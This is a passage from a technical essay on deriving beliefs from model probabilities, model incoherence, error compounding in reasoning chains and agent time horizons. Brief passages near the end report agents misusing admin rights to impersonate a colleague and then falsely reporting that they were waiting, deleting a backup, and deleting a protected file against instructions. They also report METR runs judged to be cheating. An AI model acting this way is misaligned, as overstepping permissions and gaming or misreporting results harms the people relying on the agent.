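To see why, take a minimal contradictory set of m claims. A consistent answer can support at most m − 1 of them, so their average share is at most (m − 1)/m, and they can't all be above it. Smaller sets have even lower limits. (The earlier bound on the size of contradictory sets rests on the same arithmetic.)

In the investor's example, the largest minimal set consists of "revenue grew", "the lawsuit is over" and "not both", so the quota must be above 2/3. Suppose that, of ten answers, four assert both claims, three assert only that revenue grew, and three assert only that the lawsuit is over. Each claim then gets 70% and passes. "Both" gets 40% and "not both" gets 60%, so the program accepts neither. This avoids a contradiction, but the program still can't combine the two claims it has accepted into "both".

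The required quota depends on which claims are put to a vote. If a report has 100 logically unrelated claims, the only minimal contradictory sets are a claim and its denial, so any quota above one half prevents contradictions. If the program also votes on "every claim in this report is true", m rises to 101 and the required quota rises to just over 99%. With 101 samples or fewer, only a unanimous vote meets that quota.

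Unanimous claims can always be joined, because every sample asserts all of them, but a program that requires unanimity may have to discard much of the report. Voting on whole answers also preserves consistency, though two long answers will rarely be identical. (Voting on the next step of a task avoids the problem because only one candidate wins.)

### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Because vote shares behave like probabilities, theorems about voting also apply to belief. Dietrich and List consider four conditions on a rule that turns probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs:

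- The rule works for every assignment of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability.
- The beliefs are consistent and include a verdict on every claim at issue: either the claim or its denial.
- Whether a person believes a claim depends only on that claim's own probability.
- If every probability is already 0 or 1, the person believes exactly the claims with probability 1.

Dietrich and List prove that, except in trivial cases, no rule meets all four if the claims at issue include every claim that can be formed from them with "not" and "and". They suppose that such a rule exists and apply it to a group's vote shares. The result is a voting method that treats all voters alike, because it uses only the shares, not who voted for what. But a theorem closely related to Kenneth Arrow's result on elections shows that any voting method meeting the corresponding conditions must always copy one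 particular voter. Such a method doesn't treat all voters alike, so the supposed rule can't exist.

Each way out gives up at least one condition.

| What the rule gives up | What becomes possible | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every claim | A threshold of 1, and no other rule, if beliefs must include everything that follows from them | People believe only certainties |
| A verdict on every claim, and belief in everything that follows | Any threshold above (m − 1)/m | People can't always join their beliefs |
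| Full consistency | A threshold above (k − 1)/k, which prevents contradictions among k or fewer claims | Larger contradictions can remain |
| Dependence on a claim's own probability alone | Rules such as Leitgeb's or Lin and Kelly's | A belief can change because the probability of another claim does |
| Working for every assignment of probabilities | An ordinary threshold, if certain assignments are off limits | The rule has no answer for some lotteries |
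| Agreement with certainties | Only a fixed set of beliefs, if the claims are finite in number | The beliefs ignore the probabilities |

Dietrich and List think it is best to let a belief depend on the probabilities of several claims. One such rule chooses some claims as premises, applies a threshold to them, and accepts those that meet it, along with whatever follows from them. If the investor treats the claims about revenue and the lawsuit as premises, with a threshold of 2/3, the rule also accepts that both are true, which only one sample in three supports. If there are three premises and each of three samples contradicts a different one, the rule accepts all three premises together, although no sample supports all three.

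Another rule counts a verdict of "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, adds up the differences between the verdicts and the probabilities, and chooses the consistent set of verdicts with the smallest total. The three sampled answers in the table tie under this rule, so a tie-breaker is needed.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A model's stated ratings, unlike these vote shares, may break the laws of probability. Suppose a model rates "revenue grew" at 0.94 and "revenue grew and the lawsuit is over" at 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the investor accepts the longer claim but rejects "revenue grew", which is part of it. Even inference from a single accepted claim, which is safe on Kyburg's account, then fails.

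This mistake would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit. Suppose the bettor can buy or sell tickets at the model's ratings, and each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. The bettor buys a ticket on "revenue grew" for 94 cents and sells one on the longer claim for 96 cents, gaining 2 cents immediately. If both parts of the longer claim are true, the two payments cancel out. If revenue grew but the lawsuit continues, the bettor collects another dollar. If revenue didn't grow, neither ticket pays. The bettor gains at least 2 cents in every case, and whoever trades at the model's ratings loses the same amount.

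Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of ratings is *coherent*, meaning that it fits some assignment of probabilities, exactly when no Dutch book is possible. We can therefore test whether a model's ratings are coherent without knowing which claims are true.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes. In the example, the profit is 2 cents on two $1 tickets, or 1 cent per dollar. This figure also gives the size of the smallest repair. Here, the ratings become coherent if each moves by at most 0.01, to 0.95.

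### How incoherent the ratings are

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 logically related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate chat. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

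The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that any coherent set of ratings would differ from the model's by 0.2 or more on at least one claim. A gap that large makes a threshold of 0.95 meaningless. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

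More connections between the questions increased the profit. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about what two stocks would do together raised it by 0.24 cents, more than the entire profit from the questions about one stock. Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit about tenfold. A note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. One of the largest effects came from a remark by a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

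The simplest inconsistency is between a claim and its denial. It is a contradiction only when both are accepted, since rejecting both leaves the question open. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 such pairs. With confidence taken from the token probabilities of the model Qwen3.8-27B, both the claim and its denial were rejected at a threshold of 0.5 in 196 pairs. With the model's stated confidence, both ratings were on the same side of 0.5 in 57 pairs. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, both were on the same side in 32 pairs.

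Ratings for "A and B" can also be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on forecasting questions and counted a failure if the inconsistency was at least as bad as rating an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's older model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on a claim and its denial, but only 24% of those on A, B and "A and B". This doesn't mean that it handled "and" better, because the Fréchet bounds allow a range of values for "A and B", while the probability of a claim determines that of its denial exactly. When Paleka and colleagues also asked for the probability of B given A, which determines the right value for "A and B" exactly, the failure rate was 41%.

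Measuring confidence by agreement among samples fixes some of these problems. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen model. The model's stated confidences in the different answers to a question should add up to 1, but they missed this total by 5.1 on average because it gave each answer a confidence near 1. Using each answer's share of the samples as its confidence avoids this error, since the shares always add up to 1.

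But shares from separate questions need not be consistent with each other. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as where a company's founder was born. They compared agreement on the full question with agreement on the second step after giving the model the founder's name. In 31% of cases, agreement was higher on the full question. They count these cases as incoherent because the full question also requires finding the founder. Some may be coherent, though, because a model's answers can agree on the wrong founder and that person's birthplace but disagree on where the real founder was born.

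### Asking together, and repairing the ratings

The models do much better when given related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. Asking each question separately several times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with 30 sets of forecasting questions. In separate chats, a Dutch book was possible more than half the time for almost every combination of model and probability law they tested. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Software that splits a report into claims and sends each one to a model separately therefore risks getting incoherent ratings.

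Asking about all the claims together is harder for long reports, and the result is also hard to check. Dragonevskiy notes that testing a whole set of ratings for coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set. Checking small groups of claims is quick but can miss conflicts that involve larger groups.

Another option is to correct the ratings afterwards. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers so that they fit together. The program improved results on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or forecasting accuracy. Dragonevskiy instead trained small models against an opponent that looks for profitable bets. This cut the profit from bets on claims and their denials about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced uninformative ratings. Adding a reward for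 calibration prevented the uninformative ratings, but the training did not reduce factual errors.

### Coherent ratings can still lead to contradictions

A model can be coherent and wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book is possible against the forecaster's confidence ratings, because they fit an assignment of probabilities, though not a sensible one.

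The lottery and preface paradoxes can arise even when ratings are coherent and accurate. The ratings were coherent in both the debugging example with 20 causes and the investor's report of 149 claims.

Correcting incoherent ratings can even create a contradiction. Suppose a model rates each of the 20 causes at 0.12, for a total of 2.4 instead of 1, and each denial at 0.88. The debugging tool's threshold is 0.9, so it accepts none of the denials. The smallest correction that makes the ratings coherent lowers each cause to 0.05 and raises each denial to 0.95. The tool then accepts all 20 denials, along with the claim that one of the causes is to blame.

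## Whether errors compound in long chains of reasoning

In a chain of reasoning, unlike a list of separate facts, later steps depend on earlier ones. According to a well-known argument, language models must therefore fail at any task that is long enough. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who presented it in March 2023, while chief AI scientist at Meta, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (*Autoregressive* means that a model writes one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it.) LeCun called these models doomed again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

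### How long a chain can be

In LeCun's version, every token has some chance e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If the text never returns, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Likewise, if each step of reasoning is right with probability p, a chain of n steps is entirely right with probability p^n.

To find the length at which the chance of success drops to some level s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this length the *horizon*:

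n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. For a 95% chance, the chain can have only about five steps.

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.995, a small gain on a test of single steps, increases the 50% horizon from 69 to 138 steps. Even if every model fails at some length, that length may be greater than anyone needs.

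The calculation has four premises: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, no error is repaired, and the answer is right only if every step is. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the premises fit the systems people use.

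### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

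The falling accuracy reflects new mistakes rather than an earlier wrong total carried forward, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it last reported. For example, if the total should be 150 but the model has written 140, adding 20 and writing 160 counts as correct.

### When errors lead to more errors

These new mistakes could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves, with wrong totals in a chosen share of the earlier turns, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no wrong totals, so length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals increased.

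They call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They argue that it happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors.

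The thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. This could be because their training rewards success at the task, or because the software deletes their written reasoning after each turn. Deleting earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

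*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for answering questions that need several lookups. After each lookup, the program discards the reasoning and puts the result into the question, so "the person who wrote 'Dune'" becomes "Frank Herbert". This improved the accuracy of two small Qwen3 models, but if the model finds the wrong name, nothing remains that could reveal the mistake.

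These models date from 2025 or earlier, and self-conditioning may matter less now that thinking models are common. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, a larger study, introduces a benchmark called SALT and tests more than 50 models on it, including somewhat newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program, and writing the complement of a DNA sequence (swapping A with T and C with G). Each problem has exactly one right output, so software can mark every number or letter without a human or AI judge.

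The next unit of an answer was usually right when all the earlier units were right, but later units were right only about half the time when 15% of the earlier ones were wrong. This comparison can't establish that early errors cause later ones, because a hard problem produces both. The researchers therefore edited unfinished DNA sequences, making right letters wrong or wrong letters right, and had the model rewrite a later letter. The share of errors in the whole sequence had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

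SALT's marking probably exaggerates how far errors spread. It compares outputs position by position, so a model that skips one letter and then continues perfectly is marked wrong on most of the later letters. The editing experiment has less of this problem because it changes letters without removing any.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how an error at one step affects the next. Their tasks require exact record-keeping, such as sorting a row of numbers by swapping neighbours and writing out the row after each swap. Errors appeared in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. The 8.9% must mostly count new mistakes, because a wrong row stays wrong until something corrects it, and counting inherited mistakes would bring the figure close to 100%. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, are also no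 longer current.

### The chance of the first error

Errors that breed errors seem to make long chains even more hopeless than p^n suggests. They do raise the number of mistakes, but they can't change the chance of a chain with none. Let hᵢ be the chance that step i is wrong *given that every earlier step was right*. By the chain rule,

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

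This product doesn't depend on what happens after a mistake, because it describes only chains with no mistakes. To see how much difference later steps make, consider chains of 30 steps in which a step after a correct one is wrong 3.1% of the time, as Guo and colleagues found.

| Error rate after a wrong step | Chance of no error | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (earlier errors have no effect) | 39% | 0.93 |
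| 8.9% (the measured rate) | 39% | 0.99 |
| 100% (the chain never recovers) | 39% | 10.9 |

In the last row, 36% of all steps are wrong, yet the chance of a flawless chain is 39%. Applying the product rule to the overall error rate would give a chance of around one in a million. The calculation should instead use the error rate for a step when every earlier step is correct.

For the same reason, self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon that Sinha and colleagues report, since they define it by runs without any mistake. The horizon depends only on how accuracy changes while the history is free of errors. Under that condition, accuracy fell a lot for their small models but hardly at all across 100 turns for the largest.

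LeCun's argument doesn't need errors to be independent. If each step has the same chance e of error when every earlier step was correct, the chance that a chain of n steps contains no error is exactly (1 − e)^n, however strongly one error leads to another. Wan and colleagues use this product for their lookups, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves a similar result for chains in which a program checks each step. Showing that errors cluster therefore doesn't refute the argument, which fails only if the error rate after correct steps falls towards zero fast enough as the chain goes on. If that rate were 1% at the first step, a quarter of 1% at the second, a ninth of 1% at the third and so on, a chain of any length would have a better than 98% chance of containing no error.

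The evidence is mixed on whether a model's error rate stays constant when it has made no earlier mistakes. Guo and colleagues reject a constant rate because accuracy falls faster than a constant rate would predict. For GPT-4o, they fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of making no errors then falls to 50% after 22 steps, instead of the 34 it would take if the rate stayed at 2%. However, they estimate these numbers from the share of puzzles solved at each depth, and a deeper puzzle requires the model to find a longer solution as well as keep track of it. Some of the apparent rise may come from the difficulty of finding the solution.

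In SALT's DNA task, the effect of length levels off. With the share of earlier errors held fixed, 95% of the eventual drop in accuracy occurs within the first 67 letters. If error-free sequences follow the same pattern, the probability that a longer chain has no errors will then fall as p^n does, with a lower per-step accuracy p than at the start. This leveling off need not conflict with the steady rise that Guo and colleagues fit, because their puzzles stop at a depth of 60.

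Differences in difficulty between problems can also make the error rate fall, as the two kinds of report did in the investor's case. Suppose a model makes errors at 0.1% of steps on half of its problems and at 1.9% on the other half, with independent errors within each half. The average rate of 1% would give a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, but the actual chance is 60%. At 693 steps, the actual chance is 25% instead of 0.1%, because nearly all the chains still free of errors at that length are on the easier problems. A single error rate measured on short chains can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a long chain is free of errors.

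### Longer chains and newer models

Models did much better on the running total when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not handle more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

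By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 9,750 additions. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. They also don't quite measure performance on a long chain, since a model can add the numbers in small groups and then combine the subtotals, so that no number passes through 2,176 steps.

Evidence on newer models comes from tax returns, in which many cells depend on earlier ones. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models fill in returns that accountants had prepared as tests. GPT-6, working directly from the forms and instructions, got 83.2% of cells right but only 38% of returns entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same scores, 83.6% and 40%. When GPT-6 could also search the web, it got 88.6% of cells right and 66% of returns entirely right.

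These results look bad for long calculations but are much better than the product rule would predict. If each cell had an independent 83.2% chance of being right, even six cells would all be right only 33% of the time, and a tax return has many more than six. A mistake in an early cell, such as total income, carries over to the cells that use it, so errors cluster in some returns. Han and colleagues also found that the older GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in cells with longer calculations behind them. That fits the compounding argument, although it doesn't separate mistakes a cell inherits from new ones.

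Whether the decline is exponential is harder to establish. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes exponential decay as a law for ideal reasoning models, on the grounds that every step must succeed and each does so independently. The paper also tests 11 real models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 40 questions with 30 versions each. Version 12, for example, applies the same operation 12 times. Accuracy fell as the number of operations grew, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. But a rank correlation measures only how consistently accuracy falls, so a straight-line decline could produce the same values as an exponential one.

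In their other, more specific test, Zhang and colleagues joined two unrelated maths problems in one prompt and compared the accuracy on the pair with the product of the separate accuracies, which the law predicts. Real models were often far from this prediction. Measured in logarithms, the average gap was between 0.49 and 2.37 times the average size of the prediction. Part of the gap is noise, because only eight answers were sampled per question, but the result still gives little support to the idea that one fixed success rate per step describes these models.

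### What repair changes

A model can notice a mistake and go back. The chance of never making a mistake may then be very different from the chance of finishing with the right result. Miranda proposes a simple description with two states. At each step, a chain that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

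r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

If the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.01 and the chance of recovering from one is r = 0, the chance of being on track after n steps is 0.99^n, which is LeCun's formula. With r = 0.1, a mistake lasts ten steps on average, and the chance of being on track levels off at 91% as the chain grows. Miranda suggests comparing the two curves with real success rates but has not yet reported any results.

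The floor of 91% exists only if the model can repair every kind of mistake. If one mistake in ten is of a kind it can never detect, these mistakes accumulate, and the chance of being on track still declines exponentially towards zero, though much more slowly. The 50% horizon is then between 600 and 700 steps instead of 69.

Much of the debate about LeCun's argument concerns whether models can learn to recover from errors. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter considers the argument plainly wrong, because a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it. Another replies that the longer a model writes, the less its text resembles its training data, so it has fewer examples of how to recover. This commenter expects models to recover best from the kinds of mistakes that people make and correct in public. The internet has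 many grammatical mistakes followed by correct sentences, but scientific papers rarely include failed attempts. This objection is weaker for models trained by rewarding right answers, since they can learn from recovering from their own mistakes.

A model has to find a mistake before it can repair it, and its confidence numbers are a poor guide. SALT measured how often a right unit had higher confidence than a wrong unit from the same answer. Guessing would give 50%, and many models scored between 45% and 70%. Confidence was more informative for larger pieces, such as a whole row of a matrix. Reasoning before answering made models much more accurate but made their confidence worse at separating right from wrong. Discarding single steps whose confidence falls below a threshold may therefore remove almost as large a share of the right steps as of the wrong ones.

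Outside feedback works better. Han and colleagues also had models translate the tax forms into a program, run it on example returns with known answers, and revise it when its results differed from those answers. They then tested the finished program on other returns. For the 2025 tax year, this method raised the share of entirely correct returns from 52.5% to 95% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 95% to 100% for GPT-6.

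For the 2024 tax year, however, the same procedure lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 92% to 77%. Revising a program creates new chances for error, and a mathematical model with only an error rate and a recovery rate can easily leave these out.

Retrying a single step is safer than revising everything if a check can detect when a retry is needed. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives an example with 100 steps, in which the check rejects half of all attempts and the program tries each step up to 12 times. If at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, the whole chain has a more than 95.6% chance of succeeding, and it takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without retries, the chance of getting through all 100 steps would be essentially zero.

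Allowing more retries only protects against running out of attempts. Wrong results can still pass the check, and in the worst case these errors compound. Even with unlimited retries, a 100-step chain then has a 95% chance of success only if accepted results are about 99.95% accurate, as with the investor's 100 claims. The p^n formula still applies, but p is now the accuracy of *accepted* steps, so success depends on how good the check is.

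### Right answers from wrong steps

The remaining premise is that the answer is right only if every step is. This holds for a running total, unless two mistakes cancel out, but many conclusions don't depend on every line before them. In the tax experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote a wrong formula for the cell that computes the refund on the 2024 form, so every return with a refund was wrong and the others were unaffected. A false step does more damage when more of the result depends on it, as in Adams and Levine's method for weighting the uncertainties of premises.

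A wrong chain can also end at the right answer by luck, especially when there are few possible answers. Suppose that each step is right with probability 0.99 and that, after any mistake, the model's answer to a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. After 69 steps, the chance that every step is right is 50%, but the chance of a right answer is 75%. After 693 steps, the chance that every step is right is 0.1%, yet half the answers are right. If only the answers were graded, accuracy would level off at 50% as chains got longer, even though almost none of the longest chains would be free of mistakes.

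Guo and colleagues distinguish between writing a solution without errors and solving the puzzle. Their formula concerns the chance that a written solution contains no error, but they count a puzzle as solved if the model's list of swaps produces the target order. A model can write a wrong row along the way and still list swaps that work, so accuracy on the puzzles doesn't measure how often the whole solution is correct.

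Which of the two matters depends on what someone accepts. If the investor asks a model only whether the company can carry the loan, a correct answer reached by luck is as useful as one reached by sound reasoning. But if the investor copies the debt figure from line 12 of the model's reasoning into another memo, the correct final answer is weak evidence that this figure is correct.

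## How success falls with length in agents' plans and tasks

Each step in a plan is an action whose effects remain, whereas a false line in an argument does no damage outside the argument. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or changed the account name back.

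The agent could have undone both mistakes, but other mistakes end the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a database's backup before finishing the data transfer, which then fails.

A failed action often produces an error message, which makes it easier to notice than a false line in a proof. But trying again isn't always safe, since an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it has already made.

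As in a chain of reasoning, only the mistakes that the agent doesn't repair count against the plan.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

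A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. Each task must be a single piece of work, so METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is slower on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models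 to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible systematic errors could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Cheating also affects results on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours in the previous suite, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

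### Constant or falling risk

To predict an agent's chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, we also need to know its *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, like a radioactive atom. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, which is 25% at twice the horizon and about 6% at four times. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

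People didn't fit the pattern. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the difference.)

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

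success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, citing k values of about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same k.

The table shows how much k matters when the 50% horizon is 10 hours. Its last row uses a logistic curve, the kind METR fits, with the odds of failure equal to (t/T)^b. Setting b to 0.73 gives this curve the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

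| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 20 hours | Success at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 41% | 20% |
| Logistic | 1.5 hours | 69 seconds | 38% | 16% |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes long tasks more likely to succeed and short tasks less likely. Someone who needs 99% reliability can trust this agent with nine minutes of work if k is 1, but only half a minute if k is 0.6.

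The data don't settle which curve to use. Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. This gap depends on how steep the fitted curves are, and in the table it is only about twofold. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

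The curves also extend to lengths far shorter than any task METR could set, such as the 0.4 seconds in the table. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

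A falling hazard in METR's curves doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. The curves are based on success rates for tasks of different lengths, not on when each run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a similar curve, as it does for chains of reasoning. Ord pointed this out in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task. Half the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. The agent then completes 51% of 10-hour tasks, 37% of 20-hour tasks and 25% of 40-hour tasks. With a single half-life of 10 hours, it would complete 50%, 25% and 6%. Its success rate falls more slowly with the mix, even though it doesn't improve during any task, because easy tasks make up more of its successes as length increases (96% at 20 hours).

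METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about another third. For many tasks, then, "50%" mostly describes uncertainty about whether the task is one the agent always completes or one it always fails. A trial run on a very similar task can be much more informative than the average success rate, and retrying a task that the agent always fails wastes money.

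Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty, so each extra minute of human work doesn't add the same risk of failure, even for one agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily with the logarithm of that time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

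### Where long tasks break

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 50.5% on tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours. It did not fall further on even longer tasks, where it was 52.1%.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. On a measure that gives partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. Giving the agents a notepad for important observations didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks and made six worse.

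Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. They tested two older models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in website tasks and after more of them in database tasks.

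This looks like a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's result, but the two studies measure length differently. An extra subtask can add several actions and more constraints to remember. Building longer tasks from the same families also reduces the differences in difficulty that make a hazard appear to fall. In one of their examples, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later writes and runs a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its context.

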